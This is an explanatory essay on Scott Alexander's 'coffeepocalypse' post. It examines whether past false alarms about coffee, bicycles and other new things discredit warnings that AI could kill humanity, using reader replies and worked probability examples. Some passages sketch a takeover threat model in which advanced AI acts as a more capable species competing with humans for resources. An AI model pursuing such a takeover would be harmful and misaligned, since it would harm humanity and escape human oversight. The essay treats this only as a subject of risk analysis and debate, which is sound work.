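# Scott Alexander on the "coffeepocalypse" argument about AI risk

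## The argument that past false panics discredit warnings about AI

Many people who doubt that artificial intelligence is dangerous argue that earlier generations' fears of coffee, bicycles, radio and video games came to nothing, so the fear of AI will too. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, named this the coffeepocalypse argument in a post of late April 2024. An audio edition, the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), followed on 3 May. Alexander takes the danger from AI seriously and thinks the argument is very bad. He later helped write AI 2027, a scenario with two endings, one of which has AI killing humanity.

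The dispute is about AI existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently deprives it of control over its future. People who worry about this mostly have in mind systems far more capable than humans, whose goals developers could not reliably set or correct. Unemployment and cheating in schools are separate worries, though much of the public debate conflates them with this one.

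The other common term is moral panic, which means widespread alarm about a supposed threat to society that is out of proportion to the real danger. The sociologist Stanley Cohen worked out the standard model of how such panics develop, and *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic* (Picardo, 2026) tests it against AI and against older alarms, from novels to the video game Mortal Kombat. Because a moral panic is by definition out of proportion, a person who calls the fear of AI a moral panic has already judged the danger to be small. That judgement needs a reason, and people usually cite past alarms that turned out to be false.

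### Jeffries's thread about coffee

Alexander had seen the argument many times, usually with overpopulation or global cooling as the predicted disaster that never happened. The coffee version came from a thread that Daniel Jeffries, a technology writer and former Stability AI executive, posted on X (formerly Twitter) on 31 December 2023.

Jeffries tells the history of coffee as a string of attempts to stop it. Kings and queens thought coffee houses bred revolution, and rulers shut them. Religious authorities banned the drink, and beer and wine sellers fought it to protect their trade, but coffee won anyway. Jeffries compares these sellers to media companies that fight AI. Readers had a recent example, since The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft four days earlier for training AI models on its articles. Jeffries also predicts that the warnings of "doomers", a mocking name for people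 who expect AI to end in catastrophe, will fade as people use AI.

As an argument about danger, this comes to something like the following:

1. When coffee was new, powerful people said that it would do great harm.
2. The harm did not come, and coffee became an ordinary part of life.
3. AI is new, and people now say that it will do great harm.
4. Therefore AI will not do great harm.

The conclusion does not follow from the three premises without a fourth. The missing premise could be that AI resembles coffee in whatever respect made coffee harmless, but nobody believes that. It could instead be that alarms about new things are nearly always false. Coffee would then be only one example, and the argument would depend on many other cases that readers supply from memory. A thread about coffee cannot show whether the historical record contains enough of these cases, or whether anyone has compiled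 them fairly.

### Four conclusions that are easy to confuse

Part of the difficulty is that people who tell stories like this one may want to establish quite different things:

- People will adopt AI, whatever its opponents do.
- Fear of AI will fade.
- AI will be safe.
- Warnings about new technology deserve little weight.

Coffee illustrates the claim about adoption fairly well. Rulers, clergy and commercial rivals all opposed a product that people wanted, and they lost. (Opponents sometimes succeed, as when public resistance held back nuclear power in several countries for decades.) But a product's adoption is very little evidence that it is safe. Car makers also overcame early hostility, and nearly everyone now accepts the car, yet road crashes kill more than a million people a year. Most people think the benefits of cars outweigh the known harms, but they would judge differently if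 one of those harms were human extinction.

The forecast that fear of AI will fade has the same problem. Fear can fade because people have learned that something is harmless or because they have got used to it. Drinking coffee every day for years is a reasonable test of at least some of its feared effects. Using today's AI systems shows whether they give bad advice or write bad code, and it may show something about how their successors will behave, but the existential worry is about systems with abilities that current ones lack. The public could lose its fear entirely before such a system appeared, and that would not make the system any safer.

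Jeffries's forecast has not done well so far. *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (Hammer, 2026), a column by a writer who thinks the fear is overblown, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI has the potential to "destroy humanity". That was in September 2026, after nearly three more years of people using AI. Hammer calls the result a sea change in less than a year, but the figures don't support a claim that strong, because the earlier poll in the comparison asked about data centers. Jeffries set no date, so the fear may still fade, though a majority of Americans hold it for now. Polls measure opinion about the danger, so this result is no more evidence for AI existential risk than the opposite result would have been evidence against it.

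This leaves the claim that warnings deserve little weight, which is weaker and easier to defend than the claim that AI will be safe. Someone can think the warnings are nearly worthless as evidence and still believe AI is dangerous for other reasons. In practice, people move from discounting the warnings to believing AI will be safe, because they often have no other reason for concern.

Alexander summarizes Jeffries's thread as the argument that people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and therefore AI will be safe. This is not quite fair, because much of the thread is about adoption and commercial interest. Jeffries uses the beer and wine sellers to show why an established trade attacks a newcomer, and the parallel with media companies and their lawsuits is sensible. A reader who took the whole thread as a prediction that AI will spread despite its enemies would find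 little fallacious in it.

But Jeffries brings in the doomers, who are not defending a trade as the brewers were. They say that AI may kill everyone. The history of coffee is relevant to their claim only if it gives some reason to think they are wrong, either that AI will be safe or that such warnings deserve little weight. So Alexander's one line leaves out most of the thread but includes the step that the part about doomers depends on. It would have been more charitable to read Jeffries as drawing the weaker conclusion, that such warnings deserve little weight.

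### The argument in public debate

Many others have made Jeffries's argument. Six months before the thread, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI will save the world*, which Fortune (2023) described as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words against the fear of AI. Fortune also noted that many of the startups he invests in depend on the technology. Andreessen (2023) claims that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. His evidence is the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old press alarms. A guest essay in the Daily Maverick, a South African newspaper, describes the archive's copies of faded articles about typewriters, radio, cars and air travel, with the breathless passages highlighted in yellow, and its decades of alarm about AI going back to the 1950s. Because the collection leaves out sensible alarms, it can show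 that foolish ones were common but not what share of all alarms they made up.

Andreessen is more careful than many who repeat the point. He grants that many new technologies did lead to bad outcomes, and he does not treat a panic as proof that there is nothing to worry about. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, he complains that a panic inflates "what may be a legitimate concern" into hysteria. That is an argument for calm, but it does not establish how serious the concern is.

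Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, used the comparison in London just before the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, reports that Clegg recalled a moral panic about video games in the 1980s and others about radio, the bicycle and the internet. Clegg added that people had forecast ten years earlier that self-driving vehicles would leave no truck drivers by now, yet the United States was short of them. This example is more relevant than the others because it concerns AI itself. But a forecast that AI would advance quickly and take jobs could be wrong without being much evidence about what very advanced AI would do. Clegg wanted to head off early regulation, and for that he needed only the claim that warnings deserve little weight.

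Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, applied the argument most plainly to existential risk at The New York Times's DealBook Summit in late 2024. Guo said that AI catastrophe did not worry her because such fears are typical in the history of technology, and people had once taken trains, electricity and much else for "the end of the world". This would be a strong point if it were literally true, because it would compare predictions of extinction with earlier ones. Much therefore depends on what people actually said about trains and electricity.

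Writers were still regularly making the argument in the autumn of 2026. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, describes a technological timeline "littered with apocalyptic warnings", and Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, uses history to explain why technology improves lives. Marie Boran argues the case at more length in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026), a column for the Irish site TechCentral.ie. Boran's examples include "bicycle face", an affliction Victorians expected women cyclists to develop, and "grey goo", the idea that self-replicating nanomachines might consume the living world. Boran predicts that in 30 years someone will write a column about the Great AI Panic of the 2020s.

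Grey goo is the most useful of these examples because experts examined the mechanism. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, investigated the threat from nanotechnology and concluded that the scenario was too remote to concern regulators. That gave people grounds to dismiss the fear without relying on earlier false panics, such as the one about bicycles.

In *The death of humanity*, a commentary in Fortune, Messer (2026), the co-founder of the company Collective[i], writes that forecasters spent a decade saying automation would do away with truckers, radiologists and paralegals, yet American unemployment stayed between 4.3 and 4.5 percent through 2025 and the first three quarters of 2026. Messer adds that the printing press, the car and electric light also created more work than they destroyed. Messer then says that the same people moved on to warning of extinction once the jobs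 story stopped persuading people, and that readers should discount this warning too. The unemployment figures are relevant to the forecast about jobs, but it is hard to see how they bear on whether people would keep control of a system more capable than themselves.

Two other remarks from 2026 sound similar but are different arguments. In June Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, compared an American block on foreigners' access to some of Anthropic's models to a ban on the printing press. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes his qualification: "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." LeCun was criticizing a restriction, and he could be right about it even if AI were very dangerous. In September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said of the doomers, "Their track record is horrible." His claim was about the accuracy of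 particular forecasters' own predictions, not about past panics over other things, such as coffee. Huang was answering a question about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had put the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10 to 20 percent. Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026) points out that Hinton had already called such estimates a "wild guess".

### The best reason behind it

People who make the argument have a point, and it doesn't depend on the coffee example. People raise the alarm about nearly every new thing. If they do so about as often for harmless inventions as for harmful ones, their alarm is almost no evidence that an invention is harmful. Similarly, if a car alarm goes off whenever a lorry passes, its owner is right to ignore it.

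Suppose, for illustration, that people sound the alarm over 95% of technologies that later do great harm and 90% of those that do not. An alarm is then about 1.06 times as likely for a harmful technology as for a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of 95/90). Someone who gave a new technology a 10% chance of doing great harm before hearing any alarm should raise that estimate to about 10.5% after hearing one. The alarm barely raises the estimate, but it gives no reason to lower it, and the reasons for the original 10% are unaffected.

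The best reason people have for making this argument supports the conclusion that alarm alone deserves little weight. To show that AI is safe, they would also need evidence about AI, or a record showing that new technologies seldom do great harm. That record would have to include technologies that nobody was alarmed about.

The reasoning also treats all alarm as alike. Boran concedes that this may be wrong for AI, because the loudest warnings now come from the people who build it, which the column calls a genuinely new development. If makers of harmless products rarely announce that their product might kill everyone, such an announcement is more informative than a newspaper's warning. The usual answer is that the makers have something to gain. Pitcher suspects them of using scare stories to keep attention and investment coming. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google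 Brain, suggested that large companies would find it convenient not to compete with freely available models. This applies Jeffries's point about the beer and wine sellers to the AI industry. Hogg reports Hinton's reply that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat. Self-interest is also just as common among those who call the fear a panic. Clegg worked for Meta, Andreessen and Guo invest in AI companies, and Huang sells the chips.

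## Scott Alexander's rebuttal

Alexander begins with the reply he always gives, that people have also worried about things that did happen, and asks why AI should be like the false alarms rather than the true ones. He says the people he argues with seem surprised by this, as if he had betrayed them. The reply refutes the claim that feared things never happen, since one true alarm is enough. It is much weaker against the claim that feared things seldom happen, because we would expect a few true alarms even if nine in ten were false.

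Alexander then parodies the argument by keeping its form and changing the subject. In his version, someone once thought that halibut were not fish and was wrong, so AI is also a kind of fish. Nobody would accept this, and he asks what replacing halibut with coffee adds. The coffee example at least suggests the missing premise, that alarms about new things are nearly always false. The parody shows that the argument needs a premise like this, but it doesn't rule out a good one.

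One of the two premises Alexander tries is that most technologies don't go wrong. He drops it because people argue the same way from global cooling and overpopulation, which aren't technologies. This seems too quick. Those cases show that not everyone who argues this way has the premise in mind, but Andreessen, Clegg and Guo gave technologies as examples, and the premise fits what they said.

The other argument is that the world has never ended, so prophecies of doom have an abysmal record. Alexander objects that people who warned of overpopulation or global cooling expected many deaths, not extinction, and that plenty of prophecies of mass death have come true. He adds that none of this explains the coffee example, which seems right, because nobody in Jeffries's thread feared that coffee would end the world. His point about mass death is weaker than it looks, because he lists the Black Death,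 the Second World War and AIDS without naming anyone who predicted them. A plague that nobody predicted is a missed danger, so it can't show how often predictions come true.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the same mistake on his own side

Alexander next asks whether he is ever this stupid himself, and finds a case. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and author of the leading AI textbook, likes to tell a story about Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933, Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, as Russell tells it, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was crossing a London street when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Russell concluded that a breakthrough may come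 within hours of an authority calling it "impossible". He draws a broader moral in his book *Human Compatible*: "Betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy" (quoted on Human Journey's web page about the book, *Human Compatible*).

The history is more complicated. In the Times report reproduced in *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (Cartwright, 2024), Rutherford discusses energy from atoms struck by protons. His pessimism about that method was reasonable, as the physics blog Backreaction points out in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), but Szilard's idea used neutrons. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, remembered reading the speech in the newspapers and having the idea at a traffic light, but he named no day, so "less than a day" may be right but his account doesn't establish it. He also had not identified an element that would sustain a chain reaction. Ord (2022), in *Lessons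 from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, dates the discovery of fission in uranium, which made a chain reaction practical, to December 1938.

Szilard also recalled that the speech set him thinking. If so, the short gap between the speech and his idea is not much of a coincidence, and it is a poor guide to how quickly other things thought impossible turn out to be possible.

Alexander once thought the nuclear energy story was a cute and helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was impossible. Now he asks why it is any better than the coffee story. An unkind paraphrase is that one thing people called impossible turned out to be possible, so superintelligent AI is possible too. A kinder one is that people were wrong about nuclear energy, so they might be wrong about AI. Both use a single past case to support a conclusion about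 something quite different.

The comparison is fair, though Russell was arguing for a weaker claim. He said in the same 2014 piece that none of this proved AI would be the end of the world. He only wanted readers not to rule out that possibility, whereas someone who tells the coffee story to show that AI is safe wants them to dismiss it. A single anecdote comes closer to establishing Russell's claim than to establishing that AI is safe, and Alexander goes on to ask how close it comes.

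### What one example can prove

Alexander thinks these stories achieve very little if they are existence proofs, which show that something can happen by pointing to a case where it did. If you doubt that you will win the lottery, a story about someone who won doesn't prove you wrong, and it shouldn't even make you humbler. A single case refutes only a claim of complete certainty, and few people claim to be completely certain about AI.

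Even the sceptics Russell criticised hedged their claim, so no existence proof can refute them. Alexander's review of *Human Compatible*, *Book Review* (2020), quotes Russell's attack on a major report about AI in 2030, which said that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

The lottery is a slightly unfair comparison because anyone can look up the odds. Many people who doubt that superintelligence is possible have no odds to look up and rely on experts. For them, a great physicist's mistake is some reason to rely on experts less. The coffee story is likewise some reason to rely less on people who raise alarms, but neither story shows how much less.

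Once both sides admit they are uncertain, they still have to decide what follows from that. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander's earlier reply to the economist Tyler Cowen of the blog Marginal Revolution, criticizes one answer. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea how a situation will turn out, it will be fine. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fire would bring, that every particular future with AI is a distant possibility, and that extinction is only one of these.

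Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. People wouldn't know what to expect, but they wouldn't conclude that there was nothing to worry about. One could list a hundred things the aliens might want to do, such as mine uranium, win religious converts or kill everyone. That wouldn't make the risk of being killed 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally likely and a more inventive person could always make the list longer.

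Some people argue the opposite way, that even a 1% chance of disaster, multiplied by the size of the disaster, justifies great concern. Alexander concedes that nobody has a good theory of how small the probability must be before this reasoning stops being sensible. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website that warns about AI, tells another Szilard story that is relevant here. In it, the physicist Enrico Fermi calls a chain reaction a remote possibility and explains that he means 10 percent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replies that 10 percent isn't remote. This story is better than the one about moonshine because it includes an estimate of the disputed probability, although it still gives no estimate for AI.

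### Reminding people of a pattern

On a more generous account, the storyteller knows that one case proves little and expects the audience to remember others. Russell's story might remind them of the people who said that heavier-than-air flight was impossible, or that the world had a market for perhaps five computers. The coffee story might remind them of the panics over marijuana and violent video games. The story then triggers a heuristic, a rule of thumb that people use instead of examining the case in full. With coffee, the rule would be that frightening claims about new things are usually wrong.

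Alexander objects that people can remember just as many counterexamples. People worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin until each had done widespread harm. Predictions of impossibility are sometimes right too, as with perpetual motion machines. So anyone using the heuristic has to show that moral panics are more common than missed dangers. He thinks nobody has shown this, and that it may be impossible to show.

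He had made the same point about psychology in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019). He argued that for almost any question, one can name a bias that pushes people towards either answer. People may favor a colony on the moon because they grew up on science fiction, or oppose one because they dislike new technology. In the case of AI, one person can say that humans tend to panic and another that they tend to ignore danger, and neither has made any progress. But Alexander allowed that it is fair to bring up a bias if it is news to the other person, if there is an unbiased source to turn to instead, or if someone has measured it. By that standard, "people panic too much about new technology" would be a good argument if it came with a count of how often they had done so.

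To judge a new warning, one needs to compare false alarms with true ones, which is not quite the count Alexander asks for. If a record contains 100 alarms, 90 of them false, and another 200 harms that nobody warned about, missed dangers outnumber false alarms by more than two to one. People in that world worry too little overall, yet an alarm there is still false nine times out of ten. Harms that came without warning are relevant to how dangerous the world is, and so to the prior, the probability that someone should give to a danger before hearing any warning. Some of Alexander's examples may belong among the true alarms, since a few people may have warned about a harm that most ignored.

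The result also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison. In his reply to Cowen, Alexander gave two classes that lead to opposite estimates. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But about a dozen times, a species of early human gave rise to a more intelligent one, and by his account the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk of about 100%. People on the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and advise against it. Alexander estimated at the time that there was a 33% chance AI would cause human extinction, and he didn't claim to have got that figure from either class.

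Even if people agreed on the count, a rule that is almost always right can still fail in the rare cases that matter. Alexander had described this problem in an earlier essay, "Heuristics That Almost Always Work". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Rock is Strong* retells the essay's story of a security guard in a building that burglars hardly ever enter. Whenever the guard hears a noise, it turns out to be the wind, so he eventually assumes it always is. He will be right nearly every night, but wrong when a burglar comes, which is what the owners pay him to watch for.

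Alexander admits that always demanding proof of the relevant frequencies would eliminate more than 90% of discourse. But if people may ordinarily argue from a rough sense of how often things happen, so may those who cite coffee. The objection to them must then be that their rough sense is unreliable, most likely because they remember examples that somebody selected.

### How the example was chosen

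In his last account, Alexander treats a story like this as one piece of evidence among many. He compares it to pointing out, in an argument about whether Russia will win its war with Ukraine, that Russia has good tanks. This can't settle the matter, since Ukraine may be better at other things, but no single fact could, and people reasonably build a case one fact at a time.

How much the tanks should count depends on how the speaker came to mention them. Suppose a hundred aspects of war matter about as much as tanks. If the two sides are fairly even, each will be ahead on some of them. A speaker who went looking for Russian advantages was bound to find one, so hearing about the tanks should hardly change your mind. If the speaker came across the tanks by chance, they are like a random sample from the hundred and should change your mind a little.

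The same goes for coffee, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose you think that either 90% or 50% of all alarms are false, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. Then you should think the next alarm has a 70% chance of being false, the average of the two. Somebody then picks a past alarm at random, and it turns out to be false. The chance of that was 90% in the first case and 50% in the second, so the likelihood ratio is 1.8.

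Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 1 by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 1.8 to 1, so the hypothesis that 90% of alarms are false now has a probability of about 64%. The chance that the next alarm is false is 0.64 × 90% plus 0.36 × 50%, or about 76%.

If the speaker instead searched through a hundred alarms until they found a false one, they were practically certain to succeed whether 90 or 50 of the alarms were false. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so your estimate should stay at 70%. The table compares these cases with two others.

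| What you learn | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the next alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 70% |
| One false alarm, picked because it was false | about 1 | about 70% |
| One random alarm, which was false | 1.8 | about 76% |
| One random alarm, which was true | 0.2 | about 57% |
| Ten random alarms, all false | about 357 | about 90% |

Ten false alarms that someone picked out of a hundred cases are about as weak evidence as one, because that person could easily have found ten whether or not most alarms are false. Ten drawn at random would be strong evidence, but coffee, bicycles and radio are nearly always picked examples.

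A randomly chosen true alarm moves the estimate further than a randomly chosen false one, and it would take about three false alarms to cancel it out. This gives some support to Alexander's opening reply that other fears came true. But he picked his examples too, so anyone who discounts the coffee example because it was hand-picked has to discount tobacco as well.

Alexander doubts that even a fairly drawn case would matter much, because people already know so much about which things turned out dangerous and which turned out safe. The model starts from near ignorance, so it exaggerates the effect of one case. If you already had a fair sample of 100 alarms, 70 of them false, one more false alarm would raise the false share from 70% to 70.3%. All these figures apply only to an alarm drawn from the same class as the earlier ones, and people dispute whether the alarm about AI belongs to that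 class.

### What Alexander concedes

Alexander concludes that he doesn't know what people who make the coffee argument are thinking. The best he can offer is that he failed to notice anything wrong with Russell's story when his own side told it. He asks readers to tell him if they catch him making a similar argument, so that he can work out why it seemed reasonable to him.

Alexander criticizes himself more than most polemicists do, but in the same post he asks "how can anyone be stupid enough to think this makes sense?" He says that he means the question literally, that he isn't only trying to insult people, and that he keeps trying to steelman the argument, or restate it in its strongest form. His tone probably gets in the way of steelmanning. He gives up the premise about technologies as soon as he finds a counterexample, which is easier to do if you already suspect that there is nothing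 sensible to find. If he had assumed that different people mean different things by the argument, he might have kept that premise and tested it properly.

Alexander had put forward a better version of the argument himself in the 2020 review. He was uneasy that Russell's book drew on popular fears about present-day AI that he then thought overblown, including fears about deepfakes (realistic forged videos). He imagined people in 2040 asking why they should believe AI scientists about superintelligence when the same scientists had been wrong about deepfakes, and he wondered whether they might have a point. He doubted that the public punishes anyone for being wrong, but he took the worry about lost credibility seriously. This version is about one group's record on one subject, much like Huang's later complaint about the doomers, so the halibut parody doesn't apply to it. Alexander doesn't mention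 this version in the coffee post.

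## Replies from readers and critics

Alexander had asked for help understanding the argument, and readers tried to give it in the comments on his Astral Codex Ten post. Several thought the coffee example was poor but suggested better arguments that someone citing it might have in mind.

### Starting from a low probability

One reader put the argument in terms of priors. The reader argued that people readily make dire predictions about new technology because new things are frightening and nobody can prove in advance that they are safe. Nearly all such predictions have been wrong, so someone who hears that AI could kill everyone should start by thinking that it almost certainly won't. The reader added that this is only a starting point and that people should still look at the evidence about AI.

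Alexander had already accepted most of this. His Astral Codex Ten essay of February 2022 with the story of the security guard lists claims that are almost always true, and one of them is that a potential threat won't destroy the world. Another of its parables is about what such rules do to expert advice. A volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's experts study the lava, while others secretly consult a rock with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING" on it. The second group is nearly always right, so its members get the promotions. After five hundred years they are the only experts left, and the volcano erupts. (The chance of at least one eruption in that time was about 39%.)

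These experts also do harm before the eruption, because other people treat their agreement as evidence. Someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen may become 99.999% sure after hearing several experts agree, even though the experts have only applied the same rule. The estimated risk is then a hundred times too low. The same could happen with AI. Someone who starts from a low probability because past alarms were false shouldn't lower it again on hearing that Andreessen and Clegg are calm, if they are calm because of the same false alarms.

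Another reader doubted that the two sides start with different views of how dangerous a new technology is likely to be. People who worry about AI don't expect a randomly chosen invention to cause a disaster, but they say they have specific evidence about AI. If they were simply prone to alarm, they should also be alarmed about other technologies, but one commenter observed that they are mostly enthusiastic about those.

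Critics offered two counterexamples. One was OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous. The other was COVID-19. One reader accused Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the danger of AI, of exaggerating the virus's risks. Others replied that people who said early on that the virus could be a very big deal did better than those who said it was nothing. One commenter admitted expecting about 280 million deaths, some 40 times the official count. Still, COVID-19 is a strange example of a false alarm, because it killed millions of people.

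The reader who proposed the low prior didn't go as far as putting the burden of proof on those who warn of disaster. They would then have to show, as in a British civil court, that disaster is more likely than not, and the reader wouldn't want life to go on as normal if the chance were 49%. Someone else thought that proof of a 5% chance would justify serious effort, but that nobody had supplied any. The lower threshold seems more sensible, since people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely than 5%.

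### Which past cases resemble AI

Another reader argued that new technologies are the wrong reference class, because trains and video games are tools that extend what people can do and remain under their control. The reader compared advanced AI to a new species that is more capable than humans and competes with them for resources. Humans were once such a species, and every other animal lost the competition. This is similar to Alexander's earlier comparison with the early humans who were replaced by more intelligent successors.

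One sceptic objected that people who imagine an AI with unlimited abilities need unlimited evidence for it. The first reader answered that only the AI's demand for resources has to be unlimited, and that it would only need to be more capable than people to win a competition with them. The sceptic also argued that programs which beat everyone at chess are no more intelligent than calculators, and that a collection of narrow skills doesn't amount to general intelligence. This second objection was stronger in April 2024 than it is now, when one model can do many kinds of work. Another commenter pointed out that species with different needs can thrive side by side.

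More examples of old panics can't settle this. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that advanced AI will be like earlier tools, with a 0.1% risk of disaster, and a 10% chance that it will be like a more capable competitor, with a 50% risk. Your overall estimate of the risk is about 5%, nearly all of it from the second possibility. Learning that tools were ten times safer than you had thought would hardly change that estimate, but halving the chance that AI will be like a competitor would cut it by about half.

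It is more useful to argue about what AI will be like than to cite past fears about other technologies, and some later critics have done so. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control it well enough without aligning its goals with theirs.

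### Whether to assume that these are ordinary times

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the essayist Freddie deBoer used a much wider reference class, all of human history. Copernicus denied that the Earth was the centre of the universe, and deBoer thinks people should likewise assume that they don't live at a special time. If humanity lasts 300,000 years, a life of 100 years covers about 0.03% of it (the essay mistakenly gives 0.33%). He also thinks people tend to overrate the importance of their own period. He accepts that they could be living at a special time, but says this claim needs extraordinary evidence.

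Alexander replied on 10 September 2024, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, that the chance of an event falling within one lifetime depends on how such events are distributed over history. Asteroids strike at random times, so the chance that the largest strike falls within one lifetime is about 0.03%. The number of great playwrights depends on population, and about 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. Inventions, and the dangers they bring, come with technological and economic growth. Alexander estimated that 15 to 20% of all such growth, measured in proportional terms, had happened in deBoer's lifetime. He thinks humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in the nuclear false alarm of 1983, which was also in deBoer's lifetime.

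From this he got a prior of about 30% that a singularity, which the economist Robin Hanson defines as a change as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution, will happen during a person's life. There have been two such changes, and twice 15% is 30%. The estimate is based on very few cases and assumes that the next lifetime will bring roughly as much growth as the last.

DeBoer attacks that assumption in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, a reply to Alexander. Drawing on the economist Robert Gordon, he argues that progress slowed sharply after about 1970. An American taken from 1910 to 1960 would find that ordinary homes had gained plumbing, electricity and refrigerators. One taken from 1960 to 2010 would mostly find better versions of the same things. This is a good argument against assuming endless exponential growth, but a weaker one against the 30%, because Alexander took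 his 15% from productivity figures that already include the slowdown.

DeBoer adds that by this reasoning, people in the 1810s or 1860s had just as much cause to think their times were extraordinary. They did think so, and they were arguably right, since they were living through industrialization.

Alexander's prior for an apocalypse, which he gives as "maybe 7%", is much shakier. If the world ended tomorrow, 7% of all humans who ever lived would have been alive to see it. That share is a measure of how surprising the event would be, but not of how likely it is, since humanity could have millions of years left. Alexander admits he doesn't know how to get from that share to a probability.

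He also says that priors are "easy-come, easy-go". The chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but a baby who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should discard that figure at once. One of deBoer's readers gave a similar example. Only about one flight in ten million ends with the loss of the aircraft, but that shouldn't reassure passengers who have just seen a wing come off. DeBoer and Alexander mainly disagree about whether anything has happened yet that should override the prior in this way.

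In 2026 deBoer tried to settle the matter by offering to bet Alexander that the American economy will stay "basically 'normal'" through February 2029. Kling quotes the offer in *AI and the Economy*, and zeshen lists some of the terms in *zeshen's shortform* on LessWrong. For deBoer to win, for instance, unemployment must be no higher than 18% and output no more than 35% above its February 2026 level. These limits are generous to deBoer, who would still win on output if the economy grew by 10% a year. The bet tests whether AI transforms the economy by 2029, so someone who expects AI to kill everyone in 2035 could take deBoer's side.

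### Deferring to worried experts

Another Astral Codex Ten reader thought that Alexander had mistaken the argument's target. The reader saw the coffee story as a reply to people who say that AI is dangerous because eminent experts say so, not to the technical case. Someone who can't judge the technical case has to rely on other people's opinions, so it matters to them how often eminent people have raised false alarms.

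The effect can be large. If you think a new technology has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and that experts are ten times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't, their warning should raise your estimate to about 9%. If you then learn that they are only twice as likely to warn when the danger is real, your estimate should drop to about 2%. The reader claimed that it would hardly help to learn that experts have often been right too, because you assumed as much when you first took them seriously.

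One can check this by imagining 1,000 new technologies, 10 of which will cause disasters.

| Experts warn about | True warnings | False alarms | Chance that a warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of dangerous and 9% of harmless technologies | 9 | 89 | 9% |
| 90% of dangerous and 45% of harmless technologies | 9 | 446 | 2% |
| 18% of dangerous and 9% of harmless technologies | about 2 | 89 | 2% |
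| 100% of dangerous and 9% of harmless technologies | 10 | 89 | 10% |

The reader is right about people who already trust experts to notice danger. If you believed that experts catch 90% of real dangers, learning that they catch all of them would only raise your estimate from 9% to 10%. But if you believed that they catch 18% and learned that they catch 90%, your estimate would rise from 2% to 9%. So experts' successes matter a good deal to anyone who had doubted them, which probably includes people who have heard only stories like the one about coffee.

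The false alarms are also weaker evidence against experts than they seem. In one commenter's example, experts are ten times as likely to warn about a real danger, yet 89 of their 98 warnings are false because harmless technologies are so much more common. Anyone who had thought about this would expect many false alarms and wouldn't lose much trust on hearing of one more. Another commenter argued, without using numbers, that trusting other people's opinions about new technology works better than chance, and that we always knew it would sometimes fail.

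Another problem with the comparison is that the opponents in the coffee story are kings, queens and alcohol sellers, who had no expertise in coffee's effects. One reader suggested that the physicists who built the atomic bomb and then warned about it were a closer match for Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher. Those physicists' fears are hard to dismiss as a moral panic.

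The reader who took the coffee story as a reply to deference to experts defended Russell's story about Rutherford in the same way. People used to say that human-level AI must be a long way off because experts predicted that it was, and it is reasonable to answer them with a case in which a great expert dismissed something that was about to happen. This defense seems right, and it means that Alexander was too hard on his own side. But anyone who accepts both stories should trust experts less, whether they warn or reassure. The argument then has to rest on technical grounds, and the reader advised people who worry about AI to say that their reasons are technical.

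### Rejecting an argument that one can't refute

The technical case may not help a layman decide. One reader described a layman who hears a long, convincing argument for a very strange conclusion, then an equally convincing one against it. At least one of them must contain a mistake, but the layman can't find it. Since countless people have predicted the end of the world and it hasn't ended, he decides that the mistake is probably in the argument for the strange conclusion. The reader said that if someone less articulate shortened this reasoning to a sentence or two, the result would be the coffeepocalypse argument.

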